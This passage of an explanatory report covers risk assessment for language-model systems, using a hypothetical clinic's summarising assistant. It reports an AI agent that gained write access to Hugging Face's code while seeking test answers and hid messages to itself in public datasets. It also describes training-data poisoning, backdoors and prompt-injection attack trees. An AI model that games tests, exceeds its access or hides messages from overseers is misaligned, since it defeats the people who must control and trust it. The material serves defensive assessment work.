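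The agent could have done damage, because it obtained permission to write to the company's source code, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The company reviewed that code and found no unauthorised changes, and its published packages matched their expected digests, which are hashes like those Carlini and colleagues recommend for images. But as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, finding that no unauthorised package went out does not mean that the agent lacked the access to send one. The agent also added material of its own to the site by hiding messages to itself in public datasets, so the claim that it altered nothing applies only to other people's files.

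The agent's motive makes tampering less likely. Adrien Carreira, a co-author of the technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An agent looking for test answers has no obvious reason to alter someone else's language model. This reasoning would not apply to a later intruder with the same access but different aims.

A customer who downloaded a model before 9 July can check the company's claim by comparing a hash of their copy with a hash of the file now on the site. If the hashes match, nobody has changed the file since the download. If they differ, the publisher may have released an update, so the customer would have to ask. A hash that Hugging Face itself stores is weaker evidence, because an intruder with enough access could replace both the file and its hash.

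Checking whether any public file on the site had been changed would require a dated list of hashes for every file, made before the break-in and stored where the intruder could not reach it. Signatures would also work if the publishers kept their signing keys elsewhere. noze noted that no outside forensic investigator had confirmed the company's account. An outsider with such a hash list could have checked the files without access to the company's logs.

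However, a complete set of matching hashes would show only that the models were the same after 13 July as before 9 July, so a model that someone had poisoned in June would also match.

### How much is silence worth?

These cases establish that propagandists publish on an enormous scale, that a few irrelevant words in a prompt can be associated with worse code, and that attackers use model hubs to spread malware. None of them shows how often models are faulty. To calculate that rate, an assessor would need to know how many models people had examined, how thoroughly, and how many turned out to be faulty. Counting the entries in an incident database does not help much, because the entries can include laboratory tests. For example, the OECD monitor's entry *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classes CrowdStrike's laboratory experiment as an "AI Incident" because faulty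 code could cause harm.

The reported cases were the easiest to notice. Pravda's websites are public, the malware contacted a server, and the agent left thousands of log entries. CrowdStrike concedes that it looked for political bias partly because such bias was easy to anticipate. A backdoor that changed one drug's dose in a few summaries a year would leave no such traces and would be harder to anticipate. If a doctor noticed the error, she would attribute it to the model's ordinary unreliability, and it would go unreported.

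The absence of reports about such backdoors is therefore weak evidence that they do not exist. Suppose an assessor believes there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a backdoor and, if it does, a 2 per cent chance that somebody would find and report it within a year. If a year passes without a report, her estimate should fall only to 0.98 per cent. A clean scan is much stronger evidence for the kinds of backdoor on which Microsoft tested its scanner.

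## How the assessment methods perform in trials and in practice

The clinic has to judge in advance which threats matter, because nobody would notice or report the faults it fears most. Researchers have published many methods for doing this, but they have rarely tried them on working systems or checked them against one another.

### Three methods on one company's system

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three methods on software from a local business. They began with a search of a publications database in June 2025, which returned 337 papers. Reading the titles and abstracts reduced these to 137, and reading the full texts left eight methods, all published between 2020 and 2024. The trial therefore leaves out newer methods such as Shostack's PHANTOM-B. The researchers wanted methods that were designed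 for generative AI and that somebody had already validated in a case study. Too few met both conditions, so they relaxed the second to reach three:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups a system's assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- ADMIn starts from the attacks that are possible on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI adds assets such as prompts and pretrained models to the data-flow diagram. It is the only one with its own software, which draws on public catalogues of attacks on AI.

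The company's system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The company rents its language models through a Microsoft service, much as the clinic does. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied each method to the four processes they considered to be aided by a model. They then compared the resulting threats with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of ten kinds of threat from a non-profit that publishes security guidance. One of the ten kinds did not apply to the system.

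| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption (exhausting the system's resources) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency (giving the model too much power) | No | No | No |
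| Leakage of the system's instructions | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |

A "yes" in the poisoning row is weak evidence that a method would lead the clinic to ask about its supplier's training data. The researchers located this threat in the company's own processes and data flows, such as incoming attachments. The AI-as-a-Service framework has no explicit entry for data poisoning, so they counted tampering with data on its way to the model. But a doctored attachment affects one session and does not change the model's weights. The question about training data belongs under the supply chain, where all three methods found nothing.

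They also missed misinformation, the category that includes the summary that left out the instruction to stop warfarin. The clinic's developers had found that problem earlier by treating the model as an attacker. That exercise also led them to limit what a model's reply could do to the appointments, which is the usual remedy for excessive agency. The clinic would therefore do better to use one of these methods alongside the exercise than in place of it.

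Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, especially for finding threats specific to generative AI and for the effort it would take to use regularly. ADMIn scored lower than the other two on several questions, perhaps because one of its three parts covers attacks on models and the company doesn't build models. All three methods scored lowest on threats from people's behaviour, such as trusting the output too much. The developers valued the warnings about prompt injection, poisoning and leaks. One wrote of leaks through cloud services that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". To adopt a method, they wanted checklists, a short training session and a connection to their task-tracking software.

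These ratings are first impressions. The developers had read a report on the methods but had not applied them, so their scores for effort are guesses. The report also compared the methods' coverage with OWASP's list, so the developers knew which methods had covered most of the list before rating them. All of these results concern one system at one company.

### Is a longer list of threats a better one?

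Coverage is easy to count, but counting it means treating OWASP's list as the right answer. A method gets credit for naming a category even if the specific threat it describes is far-fetched, and none for a real threat that the list omits. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an older study in which Scandariato and colleagues found that people using ordinary STRIDE tend to overlook threats. Finding that out requires knowing which threats are present.

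Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) write in *ThreMoLIA* that there is no agreed benchmark for threat models and no established measure of their quality. They plan to have a language model draft threat models and keep them up to date, so they need a way to check the drafts. They intend to build a benchmark from the measures in earlier studies, with help from security specialists.

Until such a benchmark exists, researchers use substitutes. In *PriMod4AI*, Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues have language models identify privacy threats from a data-flow diagram and two databases of known threats. They tested the method on two AI systems and reported how many threat categories it covered and how far different language models agreed. Agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are correct, because models trained on much the same web text and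 given the same database entries may well make the same mistakes.

### What attackers can reach

A list of threats may also include some that depend on access few attackers have. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* by surveying 271 people who work with AI in industry, recruited through personal contacts, social media and online groups for machine-learning engineers. Many of the 43 questions in the anonymous questionnaire were about who can reach the training data, the model and its outputs. The researchers compared the answers with the requirements of six much-studied attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion (altering an input to fool a model), model stealing, and two ways of inferring facts about the training data.

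All six attacks were relevant in practice, but academic papers were often "too generous" to the attacker. Papers on poisoning and backdoors assumed the attacker could alter an unrealistically large share of the training data, and papers on evasion and model stealing assumed an unrealistic number of queries. Companies generally either let people query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access.

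The criticism of poisoning research applies less to language models. It suits a factory that trains a model on its own sensor readings, which an outsider may be unable to alter. But a developer that trains on web data accepts text from strangers, and the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted needed only a tiny share of the training data. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks need little access. Their survey also excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so it is of little use to organisations in the clinic's position. The survey covered only public access, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be larger.

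They also recommend considering cost, since attackers will act only if they expect to gain more than they spend. None of the five probabilities in the clinic's estimate measures this directly, but it strongly affects the first, the probability that somebody attempts the attack.

Many organisations may not choose an assessment method at all. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) cites a 2025 report in which HiddenLayer said that 61 per cent of organisations deploying AI had no dedicated security strategy. HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from a high figure.

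### An attack tree for a healthcare assistant

Once the clinic has named its threats, an attack tree helps it work out how an attacker would carry out each one and which to deal with first. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and divides it into the steps that would achieve it. The attacker needs only one of the steps below an OR node, but all of the steps below an AND node.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, built such trees for a hypothetical assistant much like the clinic's. Their assistant answers questions from patients and doctors, fetches medical records and uses outside tools such as translators. They considered three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records, and cutting off access to them. They published detailed scores only for the first goal, rating the likelihood of each route to it from 1 to 5.

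| Route | Likelihood | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 | Ordinary access |
| Taking over a session | 3–4 | A stolen or planted session token |
| Intercepting web traffic | 3 | Control of part of the network |
| Manipulating the software that assigns tasks | 2–3 | Knowledge of clinical workflows and access to internal messages |
| Tampering with the model | 2–3 | Access to the weights or the training process |

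Each likelihood rating, from 1 to 5, reflects how much the attacker must know about the organisation's procedures and how technically difficult the attack is. Impact is also rated from 1 to 5, where 5 means life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system. The risk score is likelihood multiplied by impact, so misdiagnosis of a critical illness, with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, scores 20. Nagaraja and Bahsi say they based the scales on real deployments, earlier literature and the attacker's likely effort and reward. They have not yet asked doctors and security specialists whether the scores are realistic.

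Poisoning is the branch under tampering with the model that depends on the undisclosed training data. In the tree, it requires all three of these conditions: access to the training data or training process, a scheduled round of retraining or fine-tuning, and weak filtering. The clinic can't verify any of them for a hosted model. The rating of 2 to 3 covers an outsider who breaks into the infrastructure and an inside engineer, but not a stranger who posts comments on public web pages, for whom access to the data may be the easiest condition to meet.

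A better estimate for the tampering branch might not change the risk score. Nagaraja and Bahsi take the likelihood of each risk from its most feasible route, which for misdiagnosis is prompt injection, rated 4. The score would be 20 whether tampering was rated 1 or 4. An assessor who reads only the final score would not learn that the tampering rating depends on facts nobody outside the model company has.

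### How CVSS scores a flaw

A companion study of the same assistant, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, replaces the ratings for likelihood with figures from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Security teams use this standard to score software flaws from 0 to 10 and decide which to fix first. In version 3.1, part of the score measures how easy a flaw is to exploit. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable system, the formula is:

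exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

An analyst chooses a setting for each factor, and the standard supplies its weight.

| Factor | Easiest for the attacker | Hardest for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Over a network: 0.85 | Physical access: 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Low: 0.77 | High: 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None: 0.85 | High: 0.27 |
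| User interaction | None: 0.85 | Required: 0.62 |

With all four at their easiest, exploitability is 3.89. The rest of the score measures the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability (*C*, *I* and *A*), each of which has a weight of 0 for no damage and 0.56 for high damage:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. An attack that does high damage to integrity alone has an impact of 3.60, so the easiest such attack scores 7.5.

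The study gives each step in the tree an exploitability figure based on CVE, a public catalogue of known software flaws, many of which already have scores. The researchers matched each step to a similar published flaw and used that flaw's settings. If several flaws matched, they chose the most exploitable. If none matched because the threat was specific to language models, they adapted the settings of a flaw with a similar point of entry. The figures therefore look more objective than ratings from 1 to 5, but they still depend on the researchers' judgment about which known flaw resembles a threat such as poisoning.

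The researchers then combined the figures for the steps. An OR node takes the highest figure below it, since the attacker will choose the easiest option, and an AND node takes the lowest. If the attacker must gain a foothold before carrying out the attack, the whole path gets the lower of the two figures. The AND rule leaves out the added protection of having two obstacles. If an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each of two independent obstacles, the chance of passing both is 1 in 100, but the rule would give 1 in 10. The study also uses CVSS figures to estimate likelihood, although they are not probabilities.

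### Thirteen of fifteen branches with the same score

The trees for the three goals have 15 main branches in total, and 13 of them score 7.5. Tampering with the model gets the same score as prompt injection, although Nagaraja and Bahsi consider prompt injection more likely in their companion study. Both studies describe the same assistant and have the same two authors, so the difference comes from the scoring.

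*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* attributes the clustering of its scores to its choice of scenarios, which mostly involve attackers who work over a network, need no special access and do high damage of one kind. It presents the scores as a way to rank and compare, but 13 of the 15 items tie, so the ranking does not help readers decide where to start. The paper advises readers to pay more attention to how a score changes when they add protections.

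The comparison of protections is more informative. For prompt injection, the researchers assign a separate protection to each foothold an attacker might have, such as a stolen password or an infected computer.

| Protection | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| Stronger protection of users' computers only | 6.5 |
| Protection against every foothold | 5.3 |
| Cleaning and separating untrusted text only | 5.9 |
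| Protection against every foothold, plus human approval of important actions | 5.3 |

Human approval adds nothing to the score because each attack path is rated by its harder stage. Logging and alerts add nothing either, because they don't make the attack itself harder. The researchers think this avoids paying twice for the same reduction in risk. But a hospital that followed only the scores might drop an approval step that would have caught an unforeseen attack.

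The tree also requires an attacker to gain one of those footholds before injecting anything, even an instruction hidden in outside material. At the clinic, a stranger could post a letter containing an instruction in white text without using anyone's password or computer. Protecting every foothold would lower the score to 5.3 but leave this attack as easy as before.

Training data also affects the scores for leaked records. In one branch, an attacker extracts patients' details from the model, which is possible only if the model memorised them in training. CVSS has no factor for this condition, so the researchers assume it is met and give the branch 7.5. The clinic would have to make the same assumption, because it doesn't know whether its letters, or anyone else's, were in the training data.

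### Does CVSS suit language models?

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested CVSS and three other scoring systems on 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, model extraction and poisoning. They measured variation in numerical scores with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For categorical scores they used entropy, which is zero when every attack falls into the same category and rises as the attacks spread out.

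The scores varied little from one attack to another. Factors with a fixed set of values, like those in CVSS, distinguished the attacks least well, and more general factors did better. Mansour Bahar and Wazan explain that the standard systems describe technical flaws in software, whereas many of these attacks manipulate a model's decisions. A jailbroken chatbot may give dangerous advice without any data theft or loss of service.

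Their own scores are open to question, though. Three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity, rated every factor, and the researchers averaged and rounded the ratings, then reviewed the reasoning. Averaging tends to pull scores together, so it may account for some of the missing variation. As a check, the researchers had the same systems score nine old software flaws that already had official scores. All the CVSS settings matched for seven flaws, but all the settings in SSVC, a system that sorts flaws by how urgently they need attention, matched for only one. The researchers attributed most of the differences to changes since the original scoring. The CVSS match is less impressive than it looks, because the official scores had been on the web for years and the models may have learned them.

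The attacks are unlikely to be equally serious, so the small variation in their scores is probably a fault in the scoring. Two of the clinic's own threats illustrate this. The letter with white text arrives over a network, needs no privileges and has low complexity, but a doctor has to ask for a summary. If it does high damage to integrity, it scores 6.5. A backdoor that misreports a drug has the same settings except perhaps for complexity, which CVSS rates as high when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The backdoor also scores 6.5 if its complexity is low, and 5.3 if it is high.

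CVSS reduces everything researchers have measured about crawlers, filters and the number of poisoned documents to one choice between "low" and "high", which changes the score by 1.2 points. The score also doesn't reflect whether anyone is likely to try the attack, because CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, not how often attackers use it.

### Scores that depend on the analyst

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's STRIDE-AI, which shares its name with a 2021 method, uses the simpler product of likelihood and impact. It redefines each STRIDE category for AI. For instance, tampering means poisoning the data or model, and repudiation means losing any record that would connect an output to its source. Likelihood and impact each range from 1 to 5. A product of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and anything lower is low.

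The instructions reserve a likelihood of 1 for attacks that take significant resources and have no public tools, and they give poisoning a model's weights as the example. Even a catastrophic impact then produces a score of only 5, so any such attack is rated low. An assessor who had read how Graf and colleagues estimate the reach of automated commenting might also follow the instructions but choose a likelihood of 3 for poisoning through web pages, which would make the score 15, or high.

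Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz admit that their scoring "relies heavily on analyst judgment" and that different analysts may reach different scores. They leave a formal study with several assessors for later. Such a study would measure how often assessors agree when they score the same system separately.

They tested the method on one chatbot, built on the model Llama 3 8B, that read customers' emails in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They wrote 50 hostile prompts, ran each three times and recorded a success rate of 80 per cent. After they cleaned the retrieved text and marked it as untrusted, the rate was 15 per cent. They lowered the likelihood score from 4 to 2 and the risk score from 20 to 10. The percentages seem to be rounded, because each type of attack had 30 trials and no whole number out of 30 gives the reported 85 per cent. The improvement is still large and shows that the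 protections worked against those prompts, but the risk scores did not contribute to it. Another analyst could leave the likelihood at 4 despite the 15 per cent success rate, because an attacker can try again.

### Do assessments predict incidents?

These studies measure how many categories a method covers, how developers rate it, whether its scores vary, and how those scores change when protections are added. None compares an assessment with what later happened to the system. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz come closest to testing a prediction. They claim that their method correctly identified prompt injection as a critical risk, which they confirmed by running their own attacks on a chatbot they had set up to read untrusted emails.

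A proper test would collect assessments made before systems went into use, follow the systems for several years, and check whether threats with high scores caused more incidents than those with low ones. It would have to account for the fixes organisations make in response to an assessment. If a company blocks a threat rated critical and no incident follows, the rating may have been right or may have been a false alarm. The fairest test would compare threats with different scores that companies knowingly left unfixed, and would include any incidents caused by threats missing from the assessment.

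Prompt injection is probably common enough for such a study, but harmful backdoors may not be. Suppose the true chance of a harmful backdoor is 1 in 10,000 per system per year. Researchers who followed 1,000 systems for three years should expect 0.3 cases, and would probably miss any that occurred. A score for poisoning could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten without the researchers noticing.

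For rare threats, researchers could instead plant faults in a test system and give it to several teams of assessors, as others have done with models in blind audits. The results would show which faults each method misses and how closely the teams' scores agree, but not how often real attackers would exploit them. The clinic can check agreement on a small scale by having two people score its threats separately. If one gives poisoning a likelihood of 1 and the other gives it a 4, the clinic should record both scores and the reasons for them, since an average of 2.5 would hide the disagreement.

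## How risk-assessment frameworks have been adapted

Two careful assessors can score the same poisoning threat as 1 and 4 because both are guessing at facts that the supplier holds. Since 2025, governments and standards bodies have tried to give assessors more of those facts or explain how to assess risk without them. Their guidance covers the origin of data and threats that ordinary checklists omit. Outsiders have been slower to gain access to suppliers' models.

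### Records of where data came from

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and five agencies from the United States, Britain and New Zealand wrote a joint guide, *AI Data Security*, for organisations that use AI in their daily work. The NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and one of the five, released it on 22 May 2025. The agencies want organisations to treat data much as security teams treat software. Developers should hash every file and log where each dataset came from, in a record that people can add to but not rewrite. Whoever changes a dataset should sign the new version.

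A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since the curator signed it, but not that its contents were sound. If a crawler collects a planted comment about warfarin and the curator then signs the corpus, the signature will be valid even though the corpus contains the comment. The agencies acknowledge the same limit for content credentials, which are signed labels recording who made an item and how they edited it. The labels give context, but a reader cannot tell from them alone whether the item is true.

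An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software that make up an AI system. Security teams already use such lists for ordinary software, so when somebody finds a flaw in one version of a library, each organisation can search its lists for that version. A bill for a language model would let them search for base models and named datasets in the same way. If a customer learned that one model wrote insecure code, for example, they could check the bill to see whether their own product was derived from it. But the bill might list a web crawl of hundreds of millions of pages as a single entry.

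| Record | What an assessor can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches an earlier copy | Whether the earlier copy was sound |
| Digital signature | Who signed the file, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the signer checked the contents |
| Content credentials | Who made and edited an item | Whether the item is true |
| Provenance log | The address and date of each page | Who wrote the text on the page |
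| AI bill of materials | Which datasets, models and software went into the system | What each of them contains |

### Official advice on web data

The agencies divide large web datasets into curated, collected and crawled ones. In a curated dataset, such as the image list LAION-2B, the makers chose each item. The agencies tell makers to publish a hash of each item and revisit the items periodically, and they tell users to discard any download that does not match its hash. For collected datasets, such as Wikipedia, they recommend using only snapshots that a trusted party has verified, though they concede that a reviewer may miss a subtle edit.

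For crawled data, which has no curator and no original to hash, the agencies suggest relying on consensus among websites. A developer might trust a picture's caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This rule could easily go wrong for text. The Pravda network has 150 domains, so its stories would pass unless the developer knew that one operator ran them all. A correct warning about a rare drug interaction might be rejected because it appears on only one hospital's website.

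The agencies say that an organisation that lacks the resources to check a web crawl should not use one until the web has a "trust infrastructure". They also want developers to verify before use, as far as possible, that a dataset contains nothing malicious or inaccurate. CPO Magazine, a trade publication, objects that nobody can do this at the scale of the web. The agencies partly agree. They call filtering at that scale a "best-effort endeavor" and decline to prescribe a method.

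Later research has weakened one of their recommendations, which is to add clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them, provided that the poisoned examples are few. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor at every dataset size they tried, so doubling the clean text during pretraining would do little against that kind of attack. The advice is better suited to fine-tuning, where the same researchers found that training on enough clean examples after the poisoned ones nearly removed the effect.

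The agencies also tell buyers to be cautious about any model whose developer will not certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. Because this certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier that never checked its data could sign it honestly. More usefully, the agencies say a supplier should ideally describe its filtering and provide evidence that it works, such as test results. A supplier could produce this evidence by running Graf and colleagues' planted-comment test on its own pipeline.

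### Records for use after an attack

ETSI, a European standards organisation, assumes that developers will often miss poisoned data. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers to record how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it, because they will probably discover any poisoning only after training, "if at all". The record should include at least the address of each page and the date and time of collection.

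Suppose a newspaper reveals next year that someone posted false advice about warfarin on 400 health forums between March and May. A developer with the records ETSI specifies could look up which of those forums its crawler visited during or after those months, read the stored pages, and decide whether to retrain. A developer without them would have to search the whole corpus for wording it might not know, or might be unable to search at all if it had deleted the raw text.

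The clinic has a weaker claim to this information than its supplier does. ETSI requires developers to keep the records ("shall") but only recommends ("should") that they make their documentation available to the organisations that use the model. A supplier could therefore meet the requirement without telling the clinic anything.

The public summary of training content that the European Union requires does not fill this gap. Even with crawl dates like those in Anthropic's form, the clinic could not tell whether the crawler collected a planted page or whether the page survived filtering.

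### Guidance on threats

Ordinary security guidance covers faulty code, stolen passwords and badly configured servers. NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning adds attacks that work through a model's data and inputs. It also gives assessors a common vocabulary, so that they mean the same thing by terms such as "poisoning". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists the current edition of the classification as final since 24 March 2025.

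ATLAS, a public catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, serves a similar purpose with more emphasis on attackers' techniques. An assessor can go through it much as the clinic's developers went through STRIDE. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi did this for their healthcare assistant. They combined ATLAS entries with OWASP's ten categories and conventional infrastructure threats, then assigned the threats to eight security boundaries in their diagram. They treated every flow of data across a boundary as a possible attack route.

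NIST has also begun to adapt its general Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) note what AI changes for each outcome and propose a priority from 1 (highest) to 3. The following entries concern the security of an organisation's own AI systems.

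| Outcome | Proposed priority | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep inventories of data | 1 | Record the origin of datasets and how training transforms them |
| Record the likelihood and impact of threats | 1 | Consider poisoning, leaks, hostile inputs and feedback loops |
| Assess the risk of changes | 2 | Expect effects that nobody can predict without testing |
| Use likelihood and impact to set priorities | 3 | "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" |
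| Assess critical suppliers before buying | 3 | "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" |

The first three entries would improve most assessments. The last two cover the steps where the clinic needs the most help, but the draft offers nothing new for either. Standard practice assumes that the assessor has some basis for estimating likelihood when setting priorities, and that a supplier can answer the assessor's questions. Megas and colleagues point out elsewhere in the draft that buyers lack visibility into third parties' AI tools.

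The draft may still change. NIST planned to publish a fuller version for public comment in 2026, but in mid-November the page for the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 directing US departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has not altered its earlier documents, so assessors should search for this guidance under both names.

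A related NIST project would be closer to what the clinic needs. NIST keeps a large catalogue of security controls (protective measures such as access limits and audit logs), and an overlay adapts that catalogue to one type of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (NIST, 2025) proposes five overlays, including one for organisations that adapt or use a language-model assistant. By the start of December 2026, the project had released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, the latter circulated for discussion in January (NIST, 2026). The overlay for assistants was still only a proposal.

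### What ETSI requires of the clinic

ETSI's standard is further along. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard.

It contains 13 principles and assigns duties by role. The model company is a developer. The clinic is a system operator, because it puts a model to use in its own organisation, and it is also a developer of the application that its staff wrote. Several of its duties have no close counterpart in ordinary software guidance:

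- If the clinic chooses a poorly documented model, it must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add protections and share the documentation with its users.
- It must rerun evaluations on a released model that it intends to use, instead of relying on the supplier's results.
- It must manage the risk from abilities it does not need. The clinic's assistant reads text, so the developers switch off the model's image input and web browsing.
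- Where it relies on human oversight to reduce a risk, it must build technical measures that support the oversight and verify them.

The model company must in turn tell the clinic about any threat it cannot resolve. ETSI also states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after an organisation has applied its controls.

| Guidance | What it adds to an ordinary assessment | Status in late 2026 |
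|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security* | Check the origin and integrity of data, and ask suppliers to certify it | Published May 2025 |
| NIST's classification of attacks | Look for attacks through training data and inputs | Final, March 2025 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Look up attackers' techniques against AI | Public catalogue |
| Megas and colleagues' profile | List data origins, and test the effect of every change | Preliminary draft |
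| NIST's control overlays | Select controls for each type of AI system | None yet for assistants |
| ETSI's requirements | Justify poorly documented models and re-evaluate them | Adopted December 2025 |

### Letting outsiders in

None of these documents gives a buyer access to a closed model. ETSI recommends using independent security testers and having developers share their test findings with system operators, but it requires neither.

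Laws and company pledges may give outsiders more access. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits from 2028, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed third-party evaluators. These evaluators could run the planted-comment test on the real pipeline, count the pages about a given drug, or scan the weights for triggers, which the clinic cannot do.

How much an embedded evaluator can learn depends on the terms of their access. If the blind trial at Anthropic is a guide, an evaluator who works inside the company but can only send prompts may learn little more than one outside it. When a supplier cites an embedded evaluator, the clinic should ask which version of the model the evaluator examined, whether they also examined the weights and training data, and whether they could publish an unfavourable finding without the company's consent. Until it gets answers, the clinic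 should give the pledge no weight in its estimate of likelihood.

### The clinic's register of unknowns

*Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025), from the Washington think tank Atlantic Council, recommends matching every kind of data in an AI system to existing security practices to find where those practices fall short. Most of the clinic's data is easy to match. The archive of letters needs encryption and access limits, the appointments database needs narrow permissions, and the clinic's instructions to the model need version control. The summaries are new data, but the joint guide advises giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input, so each summary needs the same protection as the letter it summarizes. The clinic cannot apply any existing practice to the supplier's training data.

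The developers therefore open a register of unknowns. In each entry they record the missing fact, who could supply it, and what the clinic will assume in the meantime. They use the register to revisit their five probabilities for a backdoor that makes the model misreport a common drug.

| Step | Estimate for one year | Who could improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody attempts it | Unknown | Perhaps nobody |
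| Poisoned text gets into the training data | 1–99% | The supplier, by testing its pipeline |
| There is enough of it to change the model | 1–50% | The supplier, by planting harmless backdoors |
| The trigger turns up in the clinic's letters | Nearly 100% | The clinic |
| A doctor misses at least one error | About 89% if the backdoor alters ten summaries, and higher if it alters more | The clinic |

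The second estimate is wide because suppliers' filters may differ so much. The third relies on the developers' judgement because nobody has measured how many documents it takes to plant a subtle behaviour.

The clinic can measure the last step by planting an error in each of 60 summaries and asking its doctors to use them as they normally would, with the letters available. In this example, they miss 12, or 20 per cent, and the true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 32 per cent. At 20 per cent, the chance that they miss at least one of ten errors is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. Doctors who know about the trial may read more carefully than usual, so the real miss rate could be higher.

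If somebody attempts the attack, the chance of harm is roughly the second estimate multiplied by the third, which gives a range from 1 in 10,000 to about 50 per cent. This range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but it fairly reflects what the clinic knows. The developers record the likelihood as "unknown" instead of averaging the range, rate the impact as severe, and design the rest of the system as if the model were already compromised.

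### Unauthorised bookings

Microsoft advises teams to set "never do" boundaries for an AI system. The clinic's first boundary is that nothing in a letter may change an appointment.

The application already ignores actions during a summary, and the database now limits each booking to the logged-in patient's own appointments. Patients also get a message about every change, so they can catch errors the software misses. Staff can restore a cancelled appointment from the history.

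The developers estimate the effect with ranges. They guess that between 1 and 20 hostile letters will arrive in a year. For the share that the model obeys, they borrow the 15 and 80 per cent that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz measured on their chatbot with and without protections. Without the boundary, the clinic should expect between 0.15 and 16 unauthorised changes a year:

1 × 0.15 = 0.15 and 20 × 0.80 = 16

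With the boundary in place, an order from the model has an effect only if the application's own code fails. The developers can read and test that code, and they estimate a 1 to 5 per cent chance of failure for each order. This lowers the estimated range by a factor of 20 to 100, to between 0.0015 and 0.8 changes a year. Each change also does less damage, because the database limits it to one patient.

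None of this required any knowledge of the training data. The model may obey hostile letters as often as it did before.

### Wrong summaries

The clinic's doctors compare 1,000 real letters with their summaries and find four serious errors. Two summaries omit a drug, one names a drug but reverses the instruction about it, and one leaves out a follow-up scan. Four in 1,000 is 0.4 per cent, but with so few errors the true rate could be from about 0.1 to 1 per cent. In a year of 50,000 summaries, that means between 50 and 500 serious errors. If doctors miss 12 to 32 per cent of them, between 6 and 160 will go unnoticed.

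The developers add the program that flags any drug named in the letter but not in the summary. It would have caught two of the four errors, so they assume it halves the total.

| Risk | Before protections, per year | After protections, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised changes to bookings | 0.15–16 | 0.0015–0.8 |
| Serious summary errors that doctors miss | 6–160 | 3–80 |

The two ranges for summaries overlap so much that the clinic could not be sure of an improvement without a much larger test. The joint guide also suggests having several distinct models reach a consensus as a protection, since poisoned data may affect only some of them. A second model could list the medication changes, and the clinic could compare that list with the summary. This would probably catch some ordinary mistakes, but it would be less reliable against poisoned web text, because both models may have learned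 from the same pages.

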